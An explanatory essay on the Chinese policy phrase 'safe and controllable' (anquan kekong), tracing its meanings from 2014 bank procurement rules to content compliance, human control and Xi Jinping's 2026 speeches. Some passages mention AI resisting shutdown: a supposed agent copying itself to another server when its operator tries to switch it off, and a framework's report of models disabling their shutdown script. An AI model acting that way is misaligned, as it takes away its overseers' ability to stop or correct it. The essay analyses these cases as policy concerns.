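# "Safe and controllable" (anquan kekong) as the stated aim for AI in China

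## What the phrase says, and what it is compared with

Chinese officials, companies and research institutes use "safe and controllable" (安全可控, *anquan kekong*) to describe what artificial intelligence ought to be. A longer form is "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The phrase predates the current worry about powerful AI, since Chinese regulators applied it in 2014 to the technology that banks buy. Some readers abroad take it to express the same fear of runaway AI that Western laboratories voice, while others take it as a polite name for censorship. English has separate terms for alignment, corrigibility, human control, and compliance with content rules. Which of these the Chinese phrase matches depends a good deal on the sentence it appears in.

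A recent and authoritative example is the four-point speech with which Xi Jinping, China's president and the general secretary of its Communist Party, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The official English version, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), begins the second point by asking countries to "strengthen risk-awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable". The Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), has only 强化风险意识，确保安全可控, or word for word "strengthen risk awareness, ensure safe-controllable". It has no subject and does not mention AI; the translators supplied both. Such omissions are normal in Chinese slogans, but readers have to look elsewhere to learn who should do the controlling, what they should control, and which danger the control should avert.

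The next lines partly clarify the phrase. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, for steps against abuse and malicious use, and for AI to remain "always" under human control. The danger is therefore sometimes people misusing AI and sometimes AI escaping human control. The controller is humankind in one clause and, by implication, governments in the others, since governments pass laws. The paragraph then changes subject and ends with a complaint about countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others. The Chinese word for "security" there is again *anquan*.

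### Anquan: safety and security in one word

Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) both for safety, the absence of unintended harm, and for security, protection against threats. English translators have to choose between them, and the official translators of the Shanghai speech did not always make the same choice. They translated *anquan kekong* as "secure and controllable", and the longer formula as "safe, secure and controllable", without "reliable". They translated a phrase about giving equal weight to development and *anquan* as laying "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which is a stronger promise of caution than the Chinese. Someone who reads only the English could base an argument on a distinction between "safe" and "secure" that is not in the Chinese.

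In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), Xingyu Zhao (2026), of Wuhan University's School of Cyber Science and Engineering, argues that the double meaning also causes harm among engineers in China. Zhao starts with the British government's decision in February 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to mark a turn towards national security and criminal misuse. A Chinese writer who uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security" cannot convey this change.

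Zhao separates the two ideas with a formula from the British and American computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which safety concerns harm that the system does to its environment and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. A car whose camera misjudges a shadow and brakes on the motorway has a safety problem, though nobody attacked it. A car whose software a thief has altered has a security problem. Zhao concedes that the formula is not a full definition and that safety and security can affect each other. For example, a cyberattack may disable a train's brakes, and a maintenance password that engineers added for emergencies may give an attacker a way in. He argues that people can only study how the two interact once they have a name for each.

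Zhao's example of a self-driving car best shows what Chinese loses by using *anquan* for both safety and security. The car's makers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car has a remedy for every hazard they have identified. Suppose an attacker can get round the signature check on the car's software updates and install one that changes how the car perceives obstacles. This security threat defeats the safety argument. If the review papers call both matters *anquan* problems, Zhao says, the reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers or for proof that the signature check works. The sentence that should alert them, "security affects the safety case", becomes "*anquan* affects the *anquan* case" in Chinese. The example is hypothetical, so it shows how the confusion could do harm but not how often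 it does.

Zhao proposes that technical writers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security. Chinese already uses *anbao* for guarding embassies, staff and events. He prefers it to *anfang* (安防), which makes people think of burglar alarms and video cameras. He says the strongest objection is that the old usage is fixed, because the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, national standards, textbooks and professional qualifications all have *anquan* in their names. He answers that writers can leave official titles alone and use *anbao* alongside them in new papers and textbooks. He also argues that the fixed usage is a reason to hurry, because a confused term gets into checklists, database fields and course catalogues, where no one is present to explain the context. He adds that *anbao* will die out by itself if it saves nobody any trouble.

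The reply is reasonable for engineering papers, but it doesn't change the state's own language. Xi's sentence and the laws still use *anquan*, and readers have to work out from the surrounding words which danger the author means. Using *anbao* there wouldn't settle everything either. Suppose a chatbot gives an answer that a censor considers harmful to social stability. The formula Zhao borrows would treat this as a safety matter, because the system harms its environment, but whether there is any harm depends on who is judging. His distinction sorts dangers by their direction, while much of the disagreement over Chinese AI policy is about what counts as a danger.

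### Kekong: four senses of "controllable"

*Kekong* (可控) joins *ke*, "can" or "-able", to *kong*, "control". Like the English "controllable", it is an adjective that can be used without naming a controller, and writers attach it to different nouns. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up building a safe and controllable AI development system"), an article for the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, Zhang Hongshi (2026) writes at different points of controllable technology, consequences that people can control, and AI that always remains under human control.

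The longer formula lists "controllable" separately from "reliable", so it has to mean something more than that the system works as expected. The other word commonly paired with *kekong* is *zizhu* (自主), "independent" or "self-directed". "Indigenous and controllable" (自主可控, *zizhu kekong*) describes technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. A chip can be indigenous and controllable even if the program running on it behaves erratically, because "controllable" here refers to who makes and maintains the chip.

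It helps to separate four senses of the word, and to ask of each text what change would satisfy its author.

| Sense | Who controls | What they control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The buyer, or the state | Who owns, makes and maintains the technology | Would it satisfy the author to replace a foreign supplier with a domestic one? |
| Content | The regulator, through the company | What the system produces | Would it satisfy the author to change the system's answers and nothing else? |
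| Operational | The operator | One deployed system | Would it satisfy the author if the operator could monitor, stop and restore this system? |
| Human-control | Humankind | Advanced AI as such | Would the author still be dissatisfied if every product had an off switch but people could no longer overrule AI as a whole? |

A single article can use "safe and controllable" in more than one sense. Zhang, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, a provincial-level institute in southern China, has the phrase in his title and opens with the human-control sense, citing Xi's demand that AI stay under human control. He uses the operational sense for high-risk systems, asking for close monitoring, audit trails and a human who can step in as a last resort. He also wants better technology to identify content and trace its origin, and a stronger system for filing algorithms with the authorities,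 which at least comes close to the content sense. The procurement sense does not appear, since he wants developers to build safety technology into programming frameworks and computing infrastructure but does not ask that these be Chinese. The article is a signed opinion and commits no ministry to anything, but it shows how easily a well-placed author can move between meanings without saying so.

The human-control sense is also the one Chinese leaders use abroad. On 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Xi proposed to Donald Trump that their countries cooperate to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi Jinping pide a Trump cooperar para mantener la IA bajo control* (2026), the Peruvian newspaper Diario Correo's summary of an account by China's state news agency Xinhua.

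### Four terms for comparison

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. This definition doesn't specify which people, and a system may serve its developer's intentions but go against those of its users or the public.

Corrigibility is a system's own disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its overseers without resisting or manipulating them. If alignment has failed and a corrigible system has the wrong aims, its overseers can still repair it. Researchers have also tried to define the property formally.

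Human control means that people keep both the authority and the practical means to direct AI, overrule it and stop it. It may depend as much on outside restraints, such as limited permissions or a separate power supply, as on the system's own disposition. The failure of human control is called loss of control (失控, *shikong*), and researchers at Tsinghua University have written their own definition of it.

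Content compliance means that a system's output stays within legal and regulatory limits. Testers measure it by asking the system questions and judging the answers.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A chatbot might never discuss a forbidden subject and yet, once it works as an agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps), copy itself to another server when its operator tries to switch it off. It would be compliant but not corrigible. A program that would resist shutdown is still under human control if it runs on one sealed machine that someone can unplug, for as long as nobody moves it. And a corrigible system that a thief has stolen may accept the thief's corrections as readily as its owner's.

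Two of the four senses of *kekong* have obvious counterparts among these terms. The content sense corresponds to content compliance, and the human-control sense to human control. The operational sense is human control on the scale of a single product. No sense corresponds to alignment or corrigibility, because *kekong* describes what people can do to a system, while alignment and corrigibility concern what the system itself aims at or is disposed to do. Zhang comes closest to describing a disposition when he asks that safety change from an external add-on into an inherent attribute of the technology. His examples are robustness, testing against attacks and the detection of abnormal behaviour, and he does not mention a system's disposition to let people correct it.

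### Who issues what, and which documents bind

The Party leadership sets the policy line. Officials and scholars work from Xi's speeches, even though a speech does not create offences or fines. Zhang, for example, calls the Shanghai remarks the "fundamental guide" (根本遵循) and derives his whole programme from them.

The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, turns the line into plans. According to Zhu Yanran's (2026) report for the business news outlet Yicai, *深化拓展“人工智能+”，国常会最新部署*, the council issued "opinions" in August 2025 on AI Plus, a programme that spreads AI through science, industry, consumption and public services. At a meeting on 16 October 2026 it told officials to coordinate development with *anquan* and to hold the "bottom line" of AI safety. Ministries fill in the details, often jointly. In April 2026 ten of them issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI research,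 which specify who reviews what and how.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and TC260 matter most for the meaning of "controllable". The CAC, the internet regulator, writes the main rules on online content, and providers of public chatbots have to file their models with it. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. The framework is the fullest official account of AI risks.

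These documents differ in force. Laws of the National People's Congress, regulations of the State Council and formal rules of ministries and of the CAC bind companies, which risk penalties for breaking them. "Opinions" set out what lower authorities should promote and watch, and companies read them as a sign of rules to come. The Framework is guidance, and drafts are not binding. Most national standards are formally voluntary, but a standard gains force in practice once the regulator uses it to judge whether a model may go on sale.

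China had no general AI law in late 2026. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's planning agency, announced on 3 November that it was speeding up legislation to supervise AI from development to use, the South Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*. A commission official added that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, accidents and vulnerabilities. Until such a law passes, "safe and controllable" binds companies only through narrower rules, which may not contain the phrase.

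Some official texts choose a different third word. The CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint opinions on AI agents in May 2026, and Zhu gives their baseline as "safe, reliable and trustworthy" (安全、可靠、可信), with *kexin*, "trustworthy", where *kekong* usually stands. Item seven of the National Data Administration's draft opinions on data for AI, published on 26 November 2026, requires content compliance without using the word *kekong*. IT之家's *国家数据局：建立人工智能企业输出的风险防控机制，支持和鼓励为数据付费*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, reproduces the draft's main points. Under item seven, AI companies must take reasonable measures to prevent their systems from generating content that endangers national security, breaks other legal prohibitions or runs against "mainstream" values. Companies that have taken such measures may face less liability. Anyone who searches Chinese documents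 for the phrase alone will therefore miss part of the policy.

### What a slogan, a standard and an answer can prove

Different kinds of evidence about "safe and controllable" support different conclusions. Three kinds appear in a case from 2024 and 2025. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took the pledge as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers think alike about safeguards against catastrophic risk.

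China Media Project, a research group that follows the Chinese press, disputed that inference in 2025 by pointing to a set of standards that uses the same word. The standards list 31 "main *anquan* risks", with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. Ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to the standards, and China Media Project concluded that the standards probably reflect what the pledge means by *anquan*. The overlap is good evidence that the companies accept political content as part of *anquan*, but weaker evidence that they mean nothing else by it, since a company can worry about both forbidden answers and runaway systems.

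The group then asked three Chinese models, in English, about exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models answered with statements about the government's good work and named no programme. Alibaba's recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. This is evidence of behaviour, and it shows that models from companies under the same regime do not all answer alike, which no pledge or standard could show. The evidence is thin, because China Media Project describes a few questions and sample answers, and asked DeepSeek's model through an outside provider.

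A pledge or speech is evidence of what its author wants others to hear and, in Xi's case, of what officials will have to work towards. A standard is evidence of what regulators make companies check before release. Only a test of a model shows how it behaves, and only for the behaviour the testers tried. Questions about Uyghur culture, for example, cannot show whether a model would let its operator shut it down.

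## Its first use: buying technology for banks and networks

By 2013, Chinese officials had been using *anquan kekong* for at least five years, according to The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017). In September 2014 the banking regulator required that three-quarters of the information technology in Chinese banks be "secure and controllable" by 2019. A catalogue issued in December defined what qualified. Foreign governments and companies objected, and Beijing suspended the catalogue within four months. The regulator had to define "controllable" because it meant to check compliance. Xi does not define the term in his speeches on AI.

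### Before and after Snowden

The distrust of foreign suppliers behind the quota goes back at least to 1999. *The Encryption Debate in China* (Laskai and Segal, 2019) describes a directive that year that effectively banned foreign encryption products. After Microsoft and others protested, officials narrowed the directive in March 2000 to products whose core function was encryption. In 2007 the Ministry of Public Security introduced the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which grades computer systems from one to five by the risk they pose to national security, the public interest and social stability. From level three up, operators had to use indigenous technology for their core systems. Bank systems were at level three, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Preventing Deglobalization* (2016). Banks therefore had to buy Chinese technology seven years before the quota, although Laskai and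 Segal describe enforcement as uneven.

In 2012 a committee of the US House of Representatives warned that China might spy through network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Chinese commentators raised the same concern about American equipment in China, and called eight companies, including Cisco, IBM and Microsoft, the "Eight Guardian Warriors". Then in June 2013 Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, disclosed the extent of US surveillance. Schaub (2015), a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, thought Snowden's revelations about the PRISM programme had at least partly triggered the banking rules by showing Beijing how far its banks relied on foreign vendors. Laskai and Segal say the disclosures "reenergized" efforts already under way, which better explains why some rules predate them.

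### What the banking rules required

The China Banking Regulatory Commission issued Opinion No. 39 on 3 September 2014, together with the state planning agency and the ministries for science and for industry. KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015), a guide for clients, describes the opinion's aim as speeding up the "localisation" of banks' technology. From 2015 each bank had to raise its share of "secure and controllable" technology by at least 15 percent a year until it reached 75 percent in 2019. If that means percentage points, a bank starting from zero would reach 75 percent after five years. Each bank also had to spend at least 5 percent of its annual technology budget on research into this technology.

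Guidelines No. 317, which the regulator and the industry ministry issued on 26 December 2014, defined technology as "secure and controllable" if it met banks' information security needs and if its technical, outsourcing and supply chain risks were controllable. The definition is partly circular, but Chen, Han and Zhang, also of King & Wood Mallesons, explain the three risks. Technical risk is controllable when no product deprives the bank of its ability to identify, monitor and control risks. Outsourcing risk is the danger that a bank that uses contractors loses its own know-how, suffers interruptions or leaks information. Supply chain risk is the danger that repairs and upgrades stop because someone cuts off the supply or enforces a patent.

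Under this definition, the bank is the one in control, and only the third risk is clearly about suppliers. The first is close to the operational sense described in the last section. Someone who read only the definition could conclude that a foreign server was acceptable, provided the bank understood it and could keep it running.

An annex to the Guidelines made that conclusion harder to sustain. It sorted banks' technology into ten categories and 68 subcategories, from cash machines to consulting services, and set conditions for each. King & Wood Mallesons picked out four that applied to various products:

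- The vendor had to set up research and service centres in China.
- Chinese citizens or institutions had to own or control the intellectual property.
- The vendor had to file the source code, the human-readable text of a program, with the regulator.
- The supply chain had to be controllable, which the firm thought might amount to more localisation.

Banks had to submit their plans by 15 March 2015. In a separate self-assessment, they had to report who made their devices and which country each maker was based in. The legal news site Regulation Tomorrow called the Guidelines "Technology Procurement Rules".

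Source-code filing had a technical purpose as well as a commercial effect. Banks ran their core business on closed systems such as mainframes, and KPMG notes that they sometimes struggled to fix problems in these systems without the code. The regulator wanted banks to move gradually to clusters of ordinary servers with open designs. It told them to start with network equipment, storage and smaller servers, for which mature products were available. Vendors feared for their trade secrets, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed out that customers in other countries might worry about a product's safety if a foreign government held its code.

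In a clarification on 12 February 2015, the regulator denied that "controllable" simply meant "Chinese". Banks did not necessarily have to consider a product's nationality, and foreign firms could qualify by sharing core know-how and developing technology jointly. Source-code filing became negotiable, and a certificate of origin or of intellectual property rights would be enough for bundled software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports, however, that officials of the regulator informally acknowledged that they understood the phrase to mean local manufacture, local storage of source code and local research. The Chamber was campaigning against the rules and does not name the officials, so its report carries less weight than a published text. But the annex also supports that reading, and Schaub, who was advising companies rather than lobbying, expected that controllable systems would "in reality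 equate to localization".

### Objections, suspension and attempts at revival

Eighteen trade associations wrote to the Party's cyberspace leadership on 18 January 2015, and 17 wrote to the American government on 4 February. In its yearly review of telecommunications trade, the US Trade Representative questioned whether the rules were compatible with four World Trade Organization agreements, including those on technical barriers to trade and on services (Akin Gump, *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China's Banking Opinions*, 2015). American diplomats had raised the matter at the organisation in March, and the US commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, raised it with Premier Li Keqiang in April.

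The notice of suspension is dated 13 April. According to USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*, Zhao Zeliang, who headed the CAC's network security department, told foreign trade associations about it three days later. They included USITO, which represents American technology companies in China. Zhao said that parts of the Guidelines were out of line with China's national principles and positions, but that the government would still require the regulator to improve security in banks. In June China promised the United States that it would withdraw the Guidelines and invite comments on a new draft.

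Others soon took it up again. The insurance regulator published draft rules in October 2015 that would have required "secure and controllable" technology in its industry. The version it sent to the World Trade Organization in April 2016 dropped the references to indigenous intellectual property and domestically developed encryption but kept the phrase and much else that foreign firms disliked. In January 2016 Wang Yonghong, head of the central bank's science and technology department, proposed catalogues and quotas much like the suspended ones. He argued that American products were full of "backdoors" that gave the US government hidden access. USITO's *PBoC Official Advocates for Resuming "Secure & Controllable" Requirements in Financial Sector* reports that, to help local industry grow, Wang would for a time have tolerated lower quality and more security defects in its products. He was willing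 to give up some security (*anquan*) for more control (*kekong*).

### The phrase enters the laws

Parliament's standing committee passed the National Security Law on 1 July 2015, less than three months after the suspension. In DigiChina's English translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), Article 24 directs the state to speed up the development of "indigenous, controllable" strategic technologies. Article 25 directs it to achieve the "security and controllability" of core network technology, crucial infrastructure, and important information systems and data. Both articles set tasks for the state, and neither by itself obliges a bank to buy anything. Article 59 has more practical force because it provides for security reviews of technology products and services.

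Article 25 also goes beyond procurement, covering network management as well as core technology. It requires the state to curb online attacks, the theft of secrets and the spreading of "unlawful or harmful information", among other things. The law therefore provided for control of both equipment and content two years before China had a national plan for AI.

The Cybersecurity Law followed on 7 November 2016 and took effect on 1 June 2017. Its opening articles, which set out its purposes, call for "ensuring security" (确保安全) without adding *kekong*. The law requires a security review when operators of critical information infrastructure buy products that might affect national security. The phrase returned in the draft measures for these reviews in February 2017, which made "security and controllability" the basic criteria, The China Project reports. Reviewers were to look for the risk that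 someone might illegally control, interfere with or interrupt a product. This test covers more than the maker's nationality, because a thief or a foreign agency might take over a Chinese router too. The China Project nevertheless expected that reviewers might find domestic products more "controllable", openly or otherwise.

China's legislators later added AI to the Cybersecurity Law. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the October 2025 amendments provide for state support both for using AI in cybersecurity and for making AI programs more secure.

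### Where the procurement sense survives in AI policy

Item 2.1.4(c) of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), "supply chain *anquan* risk", says that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to build barriers to development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain, so that chips, software, tools and services may stop arriving. The obvious target of this criticism is the United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China. The item describes the same supply chain risk as in 2014, but on a larger scale and with a named cause.

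TC260 placed the item under the "inherent" risks of AI, in the same chapter as false answers and biased algorithms. An export ban isn't inherent in any model, but the classification makes more sense if AI is seen as a procurement official would see it, as an industrial system that includes its chips and tools. Still, most of the chapter's other 16 items concern defects, attacks and bad data that could affect a model from any country.

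A more direct successor to the bank rules is a set of 32 guidelines on AI, issued on 18 June 2026 to banks, including foreign banks, and insurers by the National Financial Regulatory Administration, which has taken over the work of the old banking and insurance regulators. One of their four principles is "indigenous and controllable" (*zizhu kekong*). The regulator explains this as increasing indigenous control over AI technology and equipment, and independently developing the key platforms, software and hardware that have a major effect on business. Under item 12, computing infrastructure should be indigenous and controllable, in the service of national self-reliance. Under item 19, institutions should manage their supply chains so that their applications are indigenous and controllable, and avoid depending too heavily on any single technology service. *Nation promotes safe AI adoption in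 finance* (Jiang, 2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, translates the term as "independently controllable", which hides the preference for Chinese technology from English readers.

The guidelines are less strict than the 2014 requirements, at least on paper. They contain no 75 percent quota and no requirement to file source code. Institutions are to build computing capacity "as needed", following national policy.

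### Is the AI phrase the old one carried over?

There are good reasons to think that *anquan kekong* means much the same in the AI documents as it did in the banking rules. The wording is the same, and some of the same institutions are involved. The CAC, whose official announced the suspension in 2015, now supervises the AI framework. TC260 was already writing cybersecurity standards, some of which sensitive industries had to adopt under the 2007 scheme. A supply cut also counts as an AI risk, so a call for "safe and controllable" AI may include a call for Chinese chips.

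Much of the AI material, though, raises concerns that buying from a domestic supplier would not resolve. The same framework describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, which would be just as troubling in a Chinese model. Item 17 of the bank guidelines, which makes no exception for Chinese models, requires human intervention at key points of high-risk uses such as credit approval, along with conditions for an emergency stop and a backup system or manual process.

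The remedies of 2014 wouldn't work here either. A bank's engineers could in principle read a conventional program's source code to find out why it had failed. A neural network's behaviour depends on enormous numbers of values set in training, and a bank that has all of them still can't see from them why the model refused a loan. In 2026 the financial regulator limits the role of AI instead. Under item 22, AI that institutions cannot explain well enough may only assist in high-risk uses, and a person must take the final decision.

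Critics of the banking rules suspected that security was a pretext for industrial policy. The same suspicion is less convincing when applied to talk of runaway AI. Rules that favour local intellectual property take business from foreign vendors, but a requirement to install an emergency stop burdens Chinese and American developers equally.

The AI documents seem to have inherited more from 2014 than a preference for domestic goods. The banking regulator had already asked whether a bank could monitor and control the systems it depended on, so the term had an operational sense from the start as well as a procurement one. The vocabulary has since become more distinct. In January 2015 the central bank made *anquan kekong* the principle for mobile finance and told banks to prefer *zizhu kekong* products as a means to it, according to Ren Xiao's China Securities Journal report *央行：增强移动金融安全可控能力*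 (2015). The 2026 guidelines list "indigenous and controllable" and "safe development" as separate principles and do not use *anquan kekong* at all. By contrast, the preface to TC260's framework makes "ensure *anquan kekong*" a guiding principle for the whole range of AI risks, from a chip embargo to a model that does not stop when told to.

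## Leaders' speeches and national plans, 2017 to 2026

TC260 almost certainly took that guiding principle from Xi. In his Shanghai speech of 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) opened his second point by asking for stronger risk awareness and for AI that is safe and controllable. TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework about eight weeks later, on 14 September, and the principle in its preface contains the same two demands in the same order. The first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), also drew on Xi's proposals. According to its introduction, it was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had put forward in 2023.

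Xi's pairing also had a precedent in the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, issued in July 2017. In one sentence, the council told officials to increase their risk awareness (增强风险意识) and to keep the development of AI "within a safe and controllable range" (安全可控范围内).

### A plan, eight principles and a right to stop

The 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It predicted that AI would change employment, unsettle law and social ethics, infringe privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It told officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. It also used the longer formula 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展, "ensure the safe, reliable and controllable development of AI".

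The noun in both sentences is "development". The state controls the course of an industry and the industry's effects on society. None of the four senses of *kekong* fits this well. For example, the first case officials were to watch for was a worker losing his job to a robot, which doesn't involve anyone failing to switch off a machine.

Xi himself used the longer formula in October 2018, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders. Rebecca Arcesati, head of technology research at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, notes that his fullest remarks on AI used to come from these sessions, and that outsiders saw only summaries (Arcesati, in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of 2026).

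In June 2019 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight AI governance principles. "Safe and controllable" (安全可控) is the fifth, after harmony, fairness, inclusiveness and respect for privacy. Under it the committee asked for AI systems that become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, that people can audit, supervise and trace, and that are robust and resistant to interference. The phrase describes AI systems here, and the operational sense fits. The committee came closest to alignment under the first principle, "harmony and friendliness" (和谐友好), where it asked for AI to conform to human values and ethics, and so treated this separately from controllability.

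The same committee went further in its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* of September 2021. The fourth of its six basic norms is 确保可控可信, "ensure controllability and trustworthiness". It gives people the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or halt the operation of an AI system at any time (有权随时中止人工智能系统的运行). The clause ends 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI is always under human control".

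It is unclear who holds the right to halt an AI system. The user is evidently the one who may refuse a service or leave a chat. But a loan applicant can hardly have the right to stop a bank's scoring system for everybody, so the right to halt must belong to the operator, or to "humans" (人类) as a body. The committee combined the operational and human-control senses by covering one customer's choice and humankind's control in a single sentence. It attached no penalties to the norms and did not consider a system that might resist being halted. Still, no other national text states as plainly what a person must be able to do to a machine.

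### Human control abroad, risk monitoring at home

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Its Chinese text repeats the closing clause of the 2021 norms word for word. It makes developers responsible for human control and says they should also make AI more explainable and predictable. Another passage calls for continually improving AI's safety, reliability, controllability and fairness (安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性). In the preface to its report on managing AI risk, *人工智能风险治理报告*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2024) quotes that passage as the initiative's central point about risk.

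In the initiative, China also opposes using AI to manipulate opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs. *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (Liu and Xu, 2025), from a school of Marxism in Chengdu, explains China's position on AI through Xi's doctrine of common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security. Xi developed that doctrine for relations between states, so *anquan* in the paper mostly means "security".

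On 25 April 2025 Xi told another Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented risks, though the published summary does not name any. He asked officials to speed up work on laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines. He also asked them to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, to "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable" (确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控). In the same session he used *kekong* ("controllable") about who makes the technology, calling for "indigenous and controllable" (自主可控) basic hardware and software.

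Four months later, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set out the "AI Plus" programme. "Safe and controllable" is the last of its five working principles, after forward planning, systematic layout, sector-by-sector policy, and openness and sharing. The council used the longer formula under international cooperation, again applying it to AI's "development". The item on *anquan* lists black-box models, hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic discrimination as sources of danger. The remedies include advance assessment, monitoring, and applications that are "compliant, transparent and trustworthy" (合规、透明、可信赖). The State Council mentioned neither human control nor loss of control in the document.

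The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, carries more authority because the national parliament approves it. The AI governance chapter of the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) aims for a "beneficial, safe and fair" (有益、安全、公平) environment for development. This wording also comes from the April 2025 session, where Xi used both formulas, and the planners chose the one without *kekong* for this chapter. The chapter lists the filing of algorithms with the authorities, safety assessment, risk management over an AI system's whole life, and action against data abuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks. *Kekong* appears later in the outline, in an "indigenous and controllable" system for cross-border payments in China's currency and in Belt and Road financing whose risks should be controllable.

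Between 2023 and early 2026, Chinese leaders spoke of human control mostly to foreign audiences, while officials at home were told to monitor, warn and respond. But Arcesati reports that Xi had already warned about loss of control at a Politburo session in January 2026, during a general discussion of future technologies.

### The Shanghai speech and the months after it

The best-known line of the July speech, that AI must always remain under human control, repeats the clause of 2021 and 2023 character for character. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters article carried by the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, traces the concern from TC260's 2024 framework to Xi's speech. That is right for the scenario of AI escaping, but the demand for human control is older than the framework.

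According to Arcesati, this was Xi's first known public use of the term "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) for AI specifically. It comes near the end, in a sentence built on the Chinese pattern "the more …, the more …" (越是……越要). Xi said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures that prevent loss of control. The official English translation, "constantly refine measures", drops the link between the pace of AI and the urgency of the safeguards.

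Xi also said that AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity" (人类的可信工具), but he had begun by asking how people should get along with machines once machines start to think. That question is an odd one to ask if AI is a tool, because a tool has no aims that could conflict with its user's. He came closest to alignment in his third point, on the diversity of civilisations, where he proposed to shape "the values of AI" with "humanity's common values" (全人类共同价值). Chinese officials use that expression for a fixed list of values: peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. As in 2019, the values of an AI system come under a different heading from its controllability. In his third point, Xi warned that AI might erode the world's cultures, and he did not mention systems that pursue goals of their own.

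The specialists in the DigiChina forum were cautious about how much to read into this. Arcesati thinks Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) may reflect concern about flaws in model design, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. She points to an essay in the Party's leading theory journal, published the day before the speech, which suggests a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. In that sense, people could lose control by handing their decisions to AI, even if it always obeyed them.

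Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, in the same forum, notes that Xi gave safety a prominent place in his remarks. Leaders used to put it at the end or mention it dutifully among other topics. She connects the change with Chinese models catching up, which made risks that had looked distant more immediate. She also thinks that leaders who want to be credible abroad have to engage with fears that others share.

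The first test of the new wording came in September, when journalists asked the Foreign Ministry about warnings from American AI researchers. Jacob Coxon, who had left the AI company Anthropic, had said that people building advanced AI believe it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent. *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), an agency report republished by the Indian news site ETV Bharat, quotes the reply that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, gave on 15 September. He closely paraphrased Xi's sentence, saying that since AI was developing at incredible speed, it was "all the more important" to strengthen safeguards promptly and keep it from "getting out of control". The English version of his reply is closer to Xi's Chinese than the official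 translation of the speech is.

In the remarks that ETV Bharat quotes, Guo neither accepted nor disputed the estimates of extinction, and he did not take up OpenAI head Sam Altman's call for slower progress. He repeated that China wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" and opposes its abuse. He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role. His reply confirms that Chinese diplomats may now speak of AI getting out of control, but we can infer little from it about how likely they think that is.

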